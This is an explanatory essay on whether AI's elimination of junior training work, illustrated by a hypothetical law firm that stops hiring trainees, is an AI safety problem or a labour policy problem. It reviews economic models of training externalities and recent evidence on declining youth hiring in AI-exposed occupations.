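# Whether lost skill pipelines and other society-wide harms of AI belong to AI safety or to labour policy

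## What AI safety, society-wide harm and skill pipeline mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Most of its work concerns systems that go wrong, systems that people use to cause harm and, in the future, systems that nobody can control any longer. AI may also harm a society even when it works properly and everyone uses it lawfully. One such harm could be the loss of the junior jobs in which people learn a profession. Researchers disagree about whether these harms belong to AI safety or to the people who already deal with hiring, training and unemployment.

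### A law firm without trainees

Suppose a commercial law firm takes on thirty trainees a year. They spend most of their first two years reading thousands of contracts before a merger, or thousands of emails before a trial, to find the few that matter. Then the firm buys an AI system that does this reading faster and no less accurately. Clients stop paying for trainees to do it, so the firm stops hiring trainees. Its partners are as good as they were the year before, and its clients pay less. Rival firms make the same decision for the same reasons. Ten years later, the profession lacks the lawyers who should by then be running cases on their own, because nobody trained them. As the partners retire, there may be too few experienced people to replace them.

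Some real firms have moved slightly in this direction. The Australian firm MinterEllison cut its graduate intake for 2025–26 from 104 to 72 and publicly linked the cut to AI, as Lawyers Weekly reported in *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*. Four other large firms there also took fewer graduates but deny that AI was the reason, according to LSJ's *AI to slash graduate law jobs over next decade*. In the United States, however, Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) points out that hiring of new lawyers levelled off before legal AI was in wide use. These numbers show little more than that the case is realistic.

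Document review matters because it also trains junior lawyers. The law professor Nik Guggenberger told Axios for *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training. In research covered by Legal Cheek in *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work*, sixteen senior leaders from large commercial firms similarly said that trainees built their judgement by repeatedly going through documents in bulk. When software takes over the billable work, the training disappears too, although no one at the firm decided to end it.

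The outcome in the story is uncertain. Firms could find another way to train people, and Tiffany Tucker, a careers dean at the University of Houston Law Center, told Axios that AI may create jobs in law instead of erasing the entry-level ones.

### Why the usual categories do not fit

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) list what AI safety researchers have mostly worked on: theories of how to align advanced systems with human interests, tests of whether models hold up under attack, methods for reading a model's internal workings, and checks for dangerous capabilities. Worries about accidents, misuse or loss of control motivate most of this work.

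The law firm has had no accident, because its software works as the vendor promised. The standard remedy for accidents is to make systems more reliable, but that would make this problem worse. The better the software reads contracts, the less reason the firm has to hire people who would learn by reading them. No one has misused the software either. It is made for reviewing documents, and any rule strict enough to stop the firm would forbid an ordinary and useful service.

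The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written on a mandate from a summit of governments, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The law firm's partners have not lost control in this sense, because they can cancel their AI subscription tomorrow. They have lost control of the future supply of lawyers, because they cannot recover ten years of lost trainees.

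In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) defined the two categories of risk then in common use roughly as follows. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as with faked videos for political disruption. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. They argued that both definitions cover only the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the environment and the incentives in which people act.

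Their historical example is the railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

The test for this distinction is whether changing a single agent's behaviour, for example by making one engineer more careful or stopping one criminal, would reduce the risk substantially. If it would, the accident or misuse perspective is the right guide to where to intervene. If the risk would stay about the same, the problem is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The law firm's case is structural by this test,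 because the profession would still have run short of trained lawyers if that firm had kept hiring its thirty trainees while every rival stopped.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly discuss nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict, and they were not writing about trainees. They give work half a sentence, noting that AI could displace labour if it makes replacing workers with capital more attractive. They do say that in such cases AI could harm society without any accident or obvious misuse, which describes the law firm exactly. But going from displaced workers to missing experts extends their idea and needs its own argument.

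The categories also overlap, since an accident can have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like simply a failure of the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

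The word "structural" also raises a problem about blame. In the discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That may be too kind to the partners. If they saw the shortage coming and cut the intake anyway, some people would call it negligence. It seems better to treat "structural" as a claim about where a remedy would have to work, and to leave open who is to blame.

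"Society-wide harm" and "systemic risk" are easy to confuse with this term. A society-wide harm arises from the combined effect of many uses of AI, rather than from a single faulty output, and falls on groups or institutions. The term describes the damage, whereas "structural" describes how the damage comes about. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean risk that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, including effects on the labour market. European Union law defines the term differently.

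### Skills that people lose and skills that never form

A skill pipeline is the sequence of training, junior work and supervised practice through which an occupation turns novices into experts. In a law firm, junior lawyers start with document review, move on to drafting, then handle small matters under a partner's supervision, and eventually take on their own cases. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins use the term "capability pipeline" in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis*, and argue that AI takes over the work that has historically trained junior lawyers.

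AI can leave a profession short of skill in two different ways. One is deskilling, the loss through disuse of a skill a person once had. In the most often cited example, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, before and after AI assistance became routine at their clinics. In procedures done without AI, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues give the drop as 6%, which is the difference in percentage points. Relative to the starting rate, the drop is about a fifth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats the finding as contested. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed in the meantime, and an earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection.

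Missed skill formation is the failure to acquire a skill because AI does the work through which a person would have learned it. It happens to a trainee who approves AI summaries of contracts from the first day and never reads the contracts. It also happens to a graduate whom no firm hires because AI does the junior work. Medical researchers call it never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which applies the idea to medical training, acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees. The paper suggests that such evidence may be slow to appear because tests that assume a person was once competent look for deterioration, which cannot occur in someone who never had the skill.

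The law firm is mainly a case of missed skill formation. Its partners keep their skills, at least as long as they still read some contracts themselves. The colonoscopy result concerns people who had already finished their training, so it is weaker support for worries about skill pipelines than it may seem.

Labour policy consists of public measures on hiring, training, vocational education, wages, job loss and working conditions. Examples would be a grant that pays part of a trainee lawyer's salary, or a course that retrains a legal assistant who has lost their job.

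### Two research communities

People disagree about whether lost training is a safety matter partly because the study of AI's harms developed in two fields, AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s. AI safety started from the problem of making systems behave as people intend, and drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) also traces it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect the people subject to them, and gained momentum as deployed systems began to cause visible harm. From 2018 it had two conferences of its own.

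AI safety and AI ethics researchers still work mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who wrote with whom on 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They connect the gap to complaints that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI is harming now, and that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of some 3,500 papers as disengaged from the other field. That figure probably overstates the hostility, because a paper on filtering noisy data, for example, counts as disengaged even if ethics isn't relevant to it. More relevant to the law firm, they found that studies of AI's present and near-term effects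 on labour conditions are much more prominent in AI ethics than in AI safety, so a safety researcher could read widely in the field and seldom come across the subject.

### Three questions in one

People who argue over whether lost skill pipelines are part of AI safety are often arguing about three questions at once: whether the harm is a safety matter, how important it is compared with other harms from AI, and who should act on it.

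Whether the law firm's problem is a safety matter depends on how AI safety is defined, and there are competing definitions. On the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They explicitly include economic harms, so work on the law firm's problem would qualify, but it would not automatically get priority. They think the field should prioritise projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and that work on catastrophic risks should come first only if it meets that test. One can therefore accept their whole argument and still give work on trainee lawyers a low priority.

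Excluding a harm from "AI safety" also doesn't make it minor. Someone who reserves the term for catastrophes caused by future systems will leave out the law firm, but a shortage of lawyers, doctors or engineers could still be serious. Antibiotic resistance, for example, is a grave problem that falls outside AI safety.

Who should act depends on who has the means. An AI developer cannot write training contracts for law firms, but a professional regulator can require supervised practice before anyone takes cases alone, and a government can help pay for it. Some measures are closer to the developers. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals to pace deployment so that workers have time to adapt, and to favour AI that complements people over AI that replaces them. But a harm can be a safety matter even if most of the useful tools turn out to belong to a labour ministry, just as driving examiners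 work on road safety alongside car makers and highway engineers. "AI safety" names a kind of concern and "labour policy" a set of tools, so the same harm can call for both.

In practice the answers influence each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, and which experts governments listen to. A labour economist who wants to take part when ministers discuss AI safety therefore has a motive to call lost training a safety matter, and a researcher who works on engineered pandemics and worries about funding has a motive to resist. Neither motive affects whether the law firm will have enough lawyers in ten years.

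## How AI can close the path from novice to expert

The number of experienced lawyers in ten years depends mostly on how many trainees firms hire now. Firms decide that by comparing a trainee's cost with the revenue the trainee brings in, so AI can lead them to hire fewer trainees even if every partner still believes in training.

### How junior work pays for training

Clients pay for the contract review that trains junior lawyers, so the work can fund the training. The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary.

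Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, values the junior's work much lower. A partner had to check a first-year associate's document and often send it back. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks that firms were really buying future partners and that the junior's output offset only some of the cost. He and Garicano disagree about how much a novice is worth, but on both accounts the novice's output pays for at least part of the training, and software that does the same work more cheaply removes that payment.

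Firms need the payment because they may lose the workers they train. A lawyer who has learned to run a merger can run one for any firm, including a rival that spent nothing on teaching her. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in 1962 and concluded, as *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) recounts, that firms in a competitive market would pay for none of this general training. Trainees would pay for it themselves by accepting low wages while they learn, and would earn the money back later through higher ones.

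### When a firm stops hiring

A firm gains from employing a novice for a year if

v + qS ≥ w + c

where v is the value of the novice's output that year, S is what the skill gained in that year will be worth later, q is the share of S that the firm can expect to keep, w is the wage and c is the cost of supervision. The firm keeps only a share because the novice may leave, and because a novice who stays can ask for more pay.

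In an invented example, with figures in thousands a year, the wage is 50, supervision costs 15, S is 60 and q is one half. Before AI, the novice's work is worth 45, so the firm gets 45 + 30 = 75 for a cost of 65, and it hires. Then AI drives down the price of contract review. The novice's ability and the value of an experienced lawyer haven't changed, but the novice's work is now worth only 25. The firm would get 25 + 30 = 55 for the same 65, so it doesn't hire.

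Society would still gain from the hire. The half of S that the firm cannot keep goes to the lawyer, her later employers and their clients. Counting all of S, the year is worth 25 + 60 = 85, against the same cost of 65. This assumes the wage equals what she would have produced in another job. If she would otherwise be unemployed, the gain is larger.

The training firm ignores the part of the benefit that goes to others, which economists call a training externality. With these figures, the firm stops hiring once a novice's output falls below 35, but society would lose from the hire only if output fell below 5. The harm arises between 5 and 35, where training would benefit society but no firm will provide it.

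The fall in v also makes poaching a greater risk to the firm. When the novice produced 45, the firm could break even by keeping only a third of S. Now that the novice produces 25, it has to keep two thirds. Garicano likewise says that firms used to tolerate the risk of losing people they had trained because those people did valuable work while they trained.

A lower wage seems to solve the problem. At a wage of 40, the firm pays and receives 55, so it breaks even. The trainee gives up 10 a year and gets up to 30 back if the other half of S reaches her in later pay. That is a good deal for her, and by Becker's reasoning she should take it.

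Several things can stop wages from falling that far. The graduate has to live on 40 while she trains, and a bank is unlikely to lend her the difference. Much of what she learns is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone and cannot fully write down. As Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, a lender can neither verify nor repossess it. Salary bands and ideas of fairness among colleagues also limit how far a firm can cut one trainee's pay. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) add in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that a firm hires many workers at once, so one graduate who offers to work for less will not change its decision to automate, and no graduate can make the offer on behalf of all the others.

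The necessary pay cut also grows as AI improves. If the novice's output drops to 15, the firm breaks even only at a wage of 30.

### Why the shortage comes late

Suppose 100 people a year enter a profession, train for ten years and then work as experts for thirty, so the profession has 3,000 experts. Firms then cut entry by 20% for five years before returning to normal, which removes 100 future experts, or about 3% of the total. For the first ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. Between years ten and fifteen the number falls to 2,900. It stays there until about year forty, when the missing people would have begun to retire.

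Most professions could probably absorb a loss of 3%. A permanent cut of the same size would eventually reduce the number of experts by 600, or a fifth, but anyone tracking only that number could not distinguish it from the temporary cut until year fifteen. Extra trainees hired at that point would need another ten years to qualify. Intake figures would show the cut at once, but not how much the profession will need those people later.

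Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, suggests why managers may not worry about the intake either. AI output looks like the work of skilled people, so managers conclude that they have replaced the skill too, and they hire less. Losses then build up that company accounts don't record well, such as the hours senior people spend checking AI output and the know-how that leaves with those who had it. Rohde draws on other people's research, much of it on software, and has no new data. The account plausibly explains how firms could miss the problem, but it doesn't establish that they do.

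### The apprenticeship bargain

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model one expert training one novice. The novice has no money to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later, so she works for the expert in exchange, and the expert prolongs the training to get more work from her.

Luis Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that AI affects this bargain in two ways. It makes training less profitable for the firm by raising the minimum skill a novice needs, because a novice who can do no more than the AI has nothing to sell. It may also increase what an expert can produce, since a trained lawyer who uses AI can produce more than one who doesn't, and that would make training more profitable.

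The result depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. In the current version of *Training in the Age of AI*, this is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. An earlier version divided the graduate's output by what the AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI can end it.

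A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces X a year and the interest rate is r. The trainee earns nothing but can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. To keep her, the partner must teach slowly enough that staying for the rest of the training is always worth at least as much to her as leaving. If training lasts T years, her output can then start no higher than X·e^(−rT), and it grows at the rate of interest until it reaches X. The partner's total income from her work, in today's money, is T·X·e^(−rT). Longer training gives the partner more years of free work, but the trainee has to start out less productive. The partner's income is highest when training lasts 1/r years, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%, and over that time her output grows by a factor of e.

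If a trained lawyer produces work worth 270, a beginner starts at about 100. An AI that can do work worth 50 does not change her training, because she already produces more than that. But if the AI can do work worth 180, nobody needs a beginner who produces less, so training shrinks to about four years and the partner's income from it falls by about a quarter. If the same AI also doubles the trained lawyer's output to 540, the ratio of the lawyer's output to the AI's rises to 3, and training pays better than it did before the AI.

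A ratio below e is only a warning, because training can still be profitable if the ceiling has risen enough. The model also does not establish whether society ends up with too few experts. As Afrouzi and colleagues point out, it contains no externality, and training stops when the bargain no longer covers its own costs. When Rayo tells Kellogg Insight that human knowledge could start to disappear, he is describing what would happen if many such bargains failed at once, which does not settle whether society would be making a mistake.

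### The same number of trainees, with worse teachers

Ide shows that training can deteriorate even if no junior jobs are lost. People in his model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice learns only by working beside an expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Experts differ in skill, and each needs more than one novice. Novices cannot borrow, and wages cannot fall below zero. In practice, a novice at that wage floor could be a junior banker who works very long hours for the pay.

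Now automation lets each expert manage with fewer novices. Output rises at once, partly because machines do the automated tasks better. It also rises because the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to less skilled experts, who previously had none and so produced nothing. Everyone still has a job, but some novices now learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves, so the best experts' methods spread more slowly.

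In the long run, output in the model grows each period by a factor of n^θ, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. In Ide's illustration, automation cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2, and θ is 0.5. Output immediately jumps by 68%, but growth falls from about 30% per period to about 10%. After three periods, output is roughly level with what it would have been without the automation, and after that it is lower. The discount rate in the example suggests that each period lasts about ten years, so three periods are about thirty years. Ide chose these figures to draw a graph, so the thirty years are not a forecast, but the example shows how a large early gain could hide a larger later loss.

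The best experts cut too many training places because novices cannot pay them what a place is worth. A novice would give up part of her future income to keep her place, but she can offer only her labour, which automation has made less valuable. Total welfare across all generations falls only if society gives enough weight to the future.

Ide also describes how growth could speed up if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and end up with more novices in total. He thinks the early hiring data fit displacement better, though they do not show where the displaced juniors went. Reports that graduates are moving to smaller and less prestigious firms are so far anecdotal. If he is right about displacement, counting trainee contracts would miss part of the harm, and researchers would need to know who trains whom.

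### Whether the market gets it wrong

Afrouzi and colleagues raise a similar worry with a different argument. In their model, juniors learn by doing tasks, and what they learn is useful throughout the industry. No firm takes account of how its own automation slows learning for everyone. If learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, there is little automation, and juniors learn quickly and become managers who create new tasks for the next juniors. In the other, automation is extensive and juniors learn little or nothing.

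Cheaper AI improves the high-learning state and worsens the low-learning one. Firms earn about the same profits in both, so they would have little financial reason to leave the low-learning state, and workers bear almost all of the loss. Junior wages are higher in the low-learning state, unless firms have completely automated junior work. High starting salaries would therefore be poor evidence that a profession's skill pipeline is working.

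*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that a decline can occur without any market failure. In its basic model, wages adjust freely and everyone can borrow. Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Because people prefer to have money sooner, fewer choose a career that pays late and more go into work that requires no experience. In this model, graduates choose not to join law firms, rather than being turned away as in the hiring example.

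The result depends heavily on how productive the AI is. If it is only just productive enough for firms to adopt, long-run output falls, because the small saving does not make up for the loss of novices who would have become experts. If it is much more productive, output rises and all workers are better off.

These models differ on whether a remedy could avoid hurting anyone. If firms ignore benefits that go to others, a well-designed intervention could in principle leave nobody worse off. In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, any measure that prevents the decline must hurt some workers, because people who are already senior when the AI arrives gain from the change. They get the higher senior pay without having first earned the lower junior pay. A government might still act for the sake of later generations, but it would have to justify taking something from the present one.

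The disagreement depends largely on how far junior pay can fall and whether trainees can borrow against their future earnings. Real trainees cannot borrow freely, which favours Ide's account but doesn't settle the matter, because Asriyan and colleagues find in an extension of their model that limits on borrowing can either soften or deepen the decline.

### People kept in reserve

Firms also decide how much practice to give the people they already employ. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI usually does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails, and then the worker has to do the task alone. The firm chooses h, the share of the work that it routes through the worker, between 0 and 1. A higher h lowers output today, since the worker is less good than the AI, but it affects how skilled the worker will be tomorrow. In each period the worker's skill changes by

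learning: φ · h · π(1 − π) · gap

erosion: γ · (1 − h) · (1 − π) · gap

where π is the probability that the AI fails, the gap is the difference between the AI's ability and the worker's, and φ and γ set the speed of learning and of erosion. Skill erodes when the AI works and the worker merely stands by. Learning is fastest when the AI fails about half the time, on the assumption that people need both a working system to learn from and some failures to practise on. Singh and colleagues adopted this form for simplicity, and some of their results change if people learn only from watching the AI or only from its failures.

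A worker's skill holds steady when the share of work routed through her, h, equals γ/(φπ + γ), where φ is the rate at which she learns, γ is the rate at which her skill erodes, and π is how often the AI fails. With φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, as in one of the paper's graphs, the firm must route 57% of the work through her if the AI fails 45% of the time. The share rises to 86% if the AI fails 10% of the time, and to 98% if it fails 1% of the time. So as the AI gets more reliable, people need a larger share of the work to stay able to replace it, but the firm has less reason to give them that work because it will seldom need a replacement.

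Competition for workers complicates this. Singh and colleagues model two otherwise identical firms that pay the same wages but can differ in how much their workers learn. If workers care little about learning when they choose a job, both firms provide no more practice than a firm whose workers could not leave, and usually less, as Becker's argument would suggest. If workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by offering practice, but it then favours more skilled workers over beginners. In one example, one firm gives its workers full practice and the other gives none. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47, because it can later hire people its rival trained.

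Singh and colleagues assume that employing the worker is always profitable, so their model cannot explain why a firm stops hiring trainees. It applies to trainees who are hired and then spend their days approving what the AI has written.

### What could keep the path open

The firm in the hiring example is 10 short of breaking even when the novice's output is 25. AI itself could make up the difference.

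AI could also help keep this path open by teaching. If an AI tutor answered most of the trainee's questions and cut the cost of supervision from 15 to 5, the firm would break even again. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial of a well-designed AI tutor that made students complete the reasoning steps themselves. They learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. However, the researchers tested them immediately after the lessons, so the trial did not measure how much they could do later without the tutor. AI can also help human teachers. The Slow Panic's *the apprenticeship cliff* describes a randomised experiment with Tutor CoPilot, a system that suggested to human tutors when to ask a guiding question or check a student's understanding. Their students became more likely to master the topic, and the gains were largest among tutors who had lower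 ratings beforehand.

Both results come from teaching students, where there is a syllabus and a right answer. Law firms also need people with judgement, which is harder to build into an AI tutor. Ide cites a study of a large company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. How the learner uses the AI also matters. *AI as Teammate* distinguishes tasks that a trainee hands over to AI from tasks in which AI supports her own reasoning. It warns of "mis-skilling", where a trainee acquires a flawed skill that passes for real learning. Some experiments have found that AI help leaves people less able to work alone. It seems likely that good tutoring could make training cheaper, but an AI bought to finish documents quickly will not necessarily teach trainees.

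New kinds of junior work would raise v directly. In the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, cheaper AI helps managers develop new products and services, which create tasks juniors can learn from. Ide finds that technologies which create valuable new work for novices raise growth, because the best experts then take on more novices. He cites some historical support, an estimate that 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But the figure covers jobs at every level and doesn't show that new work appears at the bottom of a profession soon enough to replace the old. Rayo would instead have universities teach broad principles, so that graduates start work already able to do more than the AI can.

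AI may also automate the hard parts of a job and leave the easy ones. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on workers depends on whether the remaining tasks require more expertise or less. If AI automates an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, so pay rises and less expert people can no longer get in. If it automates the complex tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. The same task can be simple in one occupation and expert in another. Document review is beginner's work for a lawyer but may be the most skilled thing a legal assistant does, so the same software could make it harder to enter law and easier to become a legal assistant. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) allows for a future in which AI tools let many more people do valuable work in health care, law and the skilled trades. Asriyan and colleagues likewise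 argue that automating senior tasks moves pay towards the start of a career and makes the occupation more attractive to newcomers.

The whole argument depends on the value of becoming an expert, which also changes when AI automates senior work. If AI makes experienced lawyers more productive and S rises from 60 to 80, the firm's half is worth 40 and the firm breaks even without any other change. If AI can do most of what a partner does by the time the trainee would have qualified, S might be only 30. Training her would then cost society 65 and bring in 55, and on these figures the profession would be right to stop. The formal models mostly assume that human experts keep a valuable role. People who expect AI to do senior work within ten years should therefore worry less about the lost output of future experts, unless they still want someone who can tell when the AI is wrong.

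## What studies show about junior hiring and skill loss

Economic models show how a skill pipeline could fail. AI is causing such a failure now only if firms are hiring fewer juniors, AI is one of the reasons, and the people affected are learning less than they otherwise would. Researchers have good data on hiring, but they disagree about how much of the change AI caused and have studied learning mostly in short experiments.

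### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the records of firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist with. Exposure does not measure whether anyone in the job uses AI.

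From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, which is the study's headline figure. About half of that gap is an actual fall in jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%.

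The details fit the account in which firms stop taking trainees. Firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young people already in those jobs are not leaving at a higher rate than before. Pay has hardly adjusted, and the real starting pay of young recruits shows no clear relation to AI exposure. ADP's base pay figures exclude bonuses, commissions and overtime, so they could miss some adjustment.

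The study's main weakness is that it covers only ADP's clients, not the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the survey, too few to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The finding is therefore much better supported for offices like the law firm's than for the economy as a whole.

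Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, grouped American workers by industry and state and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the fifth of groups most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate dropped immediately and had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was measured against a smaller young workforce. The records list workers' industries but not their occupations, so a young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed along with the programmers.

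### Firms that adopted AI

A firm can employ many people in occupations exposed to AI and still barely use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore looked for firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. In the May 2026 version, they found 10,433 such firms among about 281,000 in American job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. These were less than 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

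Junior employment at AI adopters and at other firms had moved in parallel since 2015. From early 2023, it fell at adopters relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, to remove effects common to the whole firm, and again found a drop of about 9%. The cause was slower hiring, as in the ADP data.

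They also examined which tasks the advertisements listed. Tasks that AI can do disappeared disproportionately from junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, but there was little sign that juniors were getting tasks that seniors used to do. This matters for training because a firm could in principle use AI to move novices to harder work sooner. Promotions did rise, but by too little to account for many of the missing juniors.

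Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, which is a problem for this study because few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected to automate these jobs soon, though they cannot test this with their data. If those firms expected too much of AI, the fall could be temporary. Adopters also differ from other firms in many ways, so a second comparison, timed around each firm's own first advertisement, is useful. It showed no difference in the eight quarters before the advertisement and a fall of about 8% in the eight quarters after. Some firms in the comparison group must also have used AI without advertising for anyone, which would make the estimate too low.

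Klein Teeselink (2025) found in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* that British firms highly exposed to AI reduced employment by about 4.5% and junior positions by about 5.8% compared with less exposed firms. The two figures are close, so much of the decline may reflect firms shrinking at every level. He also measured firms' exposure to AI, not whether they had adopted it.

Employers give conflicting accounts of how AI affects entry-level hiring. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it. The employers surveyed for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) expected AI to reduce hiring, significantly more for entry-level staff. Such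 surveys count firms, not jobs, so one large firm that stops hiring graduates can remove more jobs than dozens of small firms add by each hiring one more.

### Youth employment in South Korea

The Bank of Korea published employment figures in August 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026), people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier, and 94% of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI. IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that youth employment in IT services fell by 31.4%. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period. Young people made up 36.9% of new hires before the pandemic and 29.3% in 2024–26.

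These figures are mostly counts of jobs, and Korea has fewer young people every year. In The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder*, Oh Samil, who leads the bank's employment research, acknowledged that the shrinking population explains part of the fall reported in an earlier edition of the study. Population decline alone should reduce youth employment in every industry, so it doesn't easily explain why exposed industries lost so much more. But the 94% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of Korea's young workers were in those industries at the start.

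Korean firms had also begun to prefer experienced recruits before generative AI arrived. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that large technology companies have largely stopped hiring new programmers in annual cohorts, and that entry-level positions made up only 4.4% of IT job postings. Oh thinks hiring was already changing and AI has accelerated the change. In Korea, unlike in the United States, young people in exposed industries are also losing jobs they already had (about 49,000 in the past four years, compared with 37,000 in 2016–19), a difference that matters for training.

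### Why national figures show little

Several studies have found little or no effect of AI on the labour market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark to government records. It found that using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than about 2%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) found no clear disruption in the mix of occupations in the United States nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

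The most recent study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), used a monthly government survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when most of them look for a first job. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

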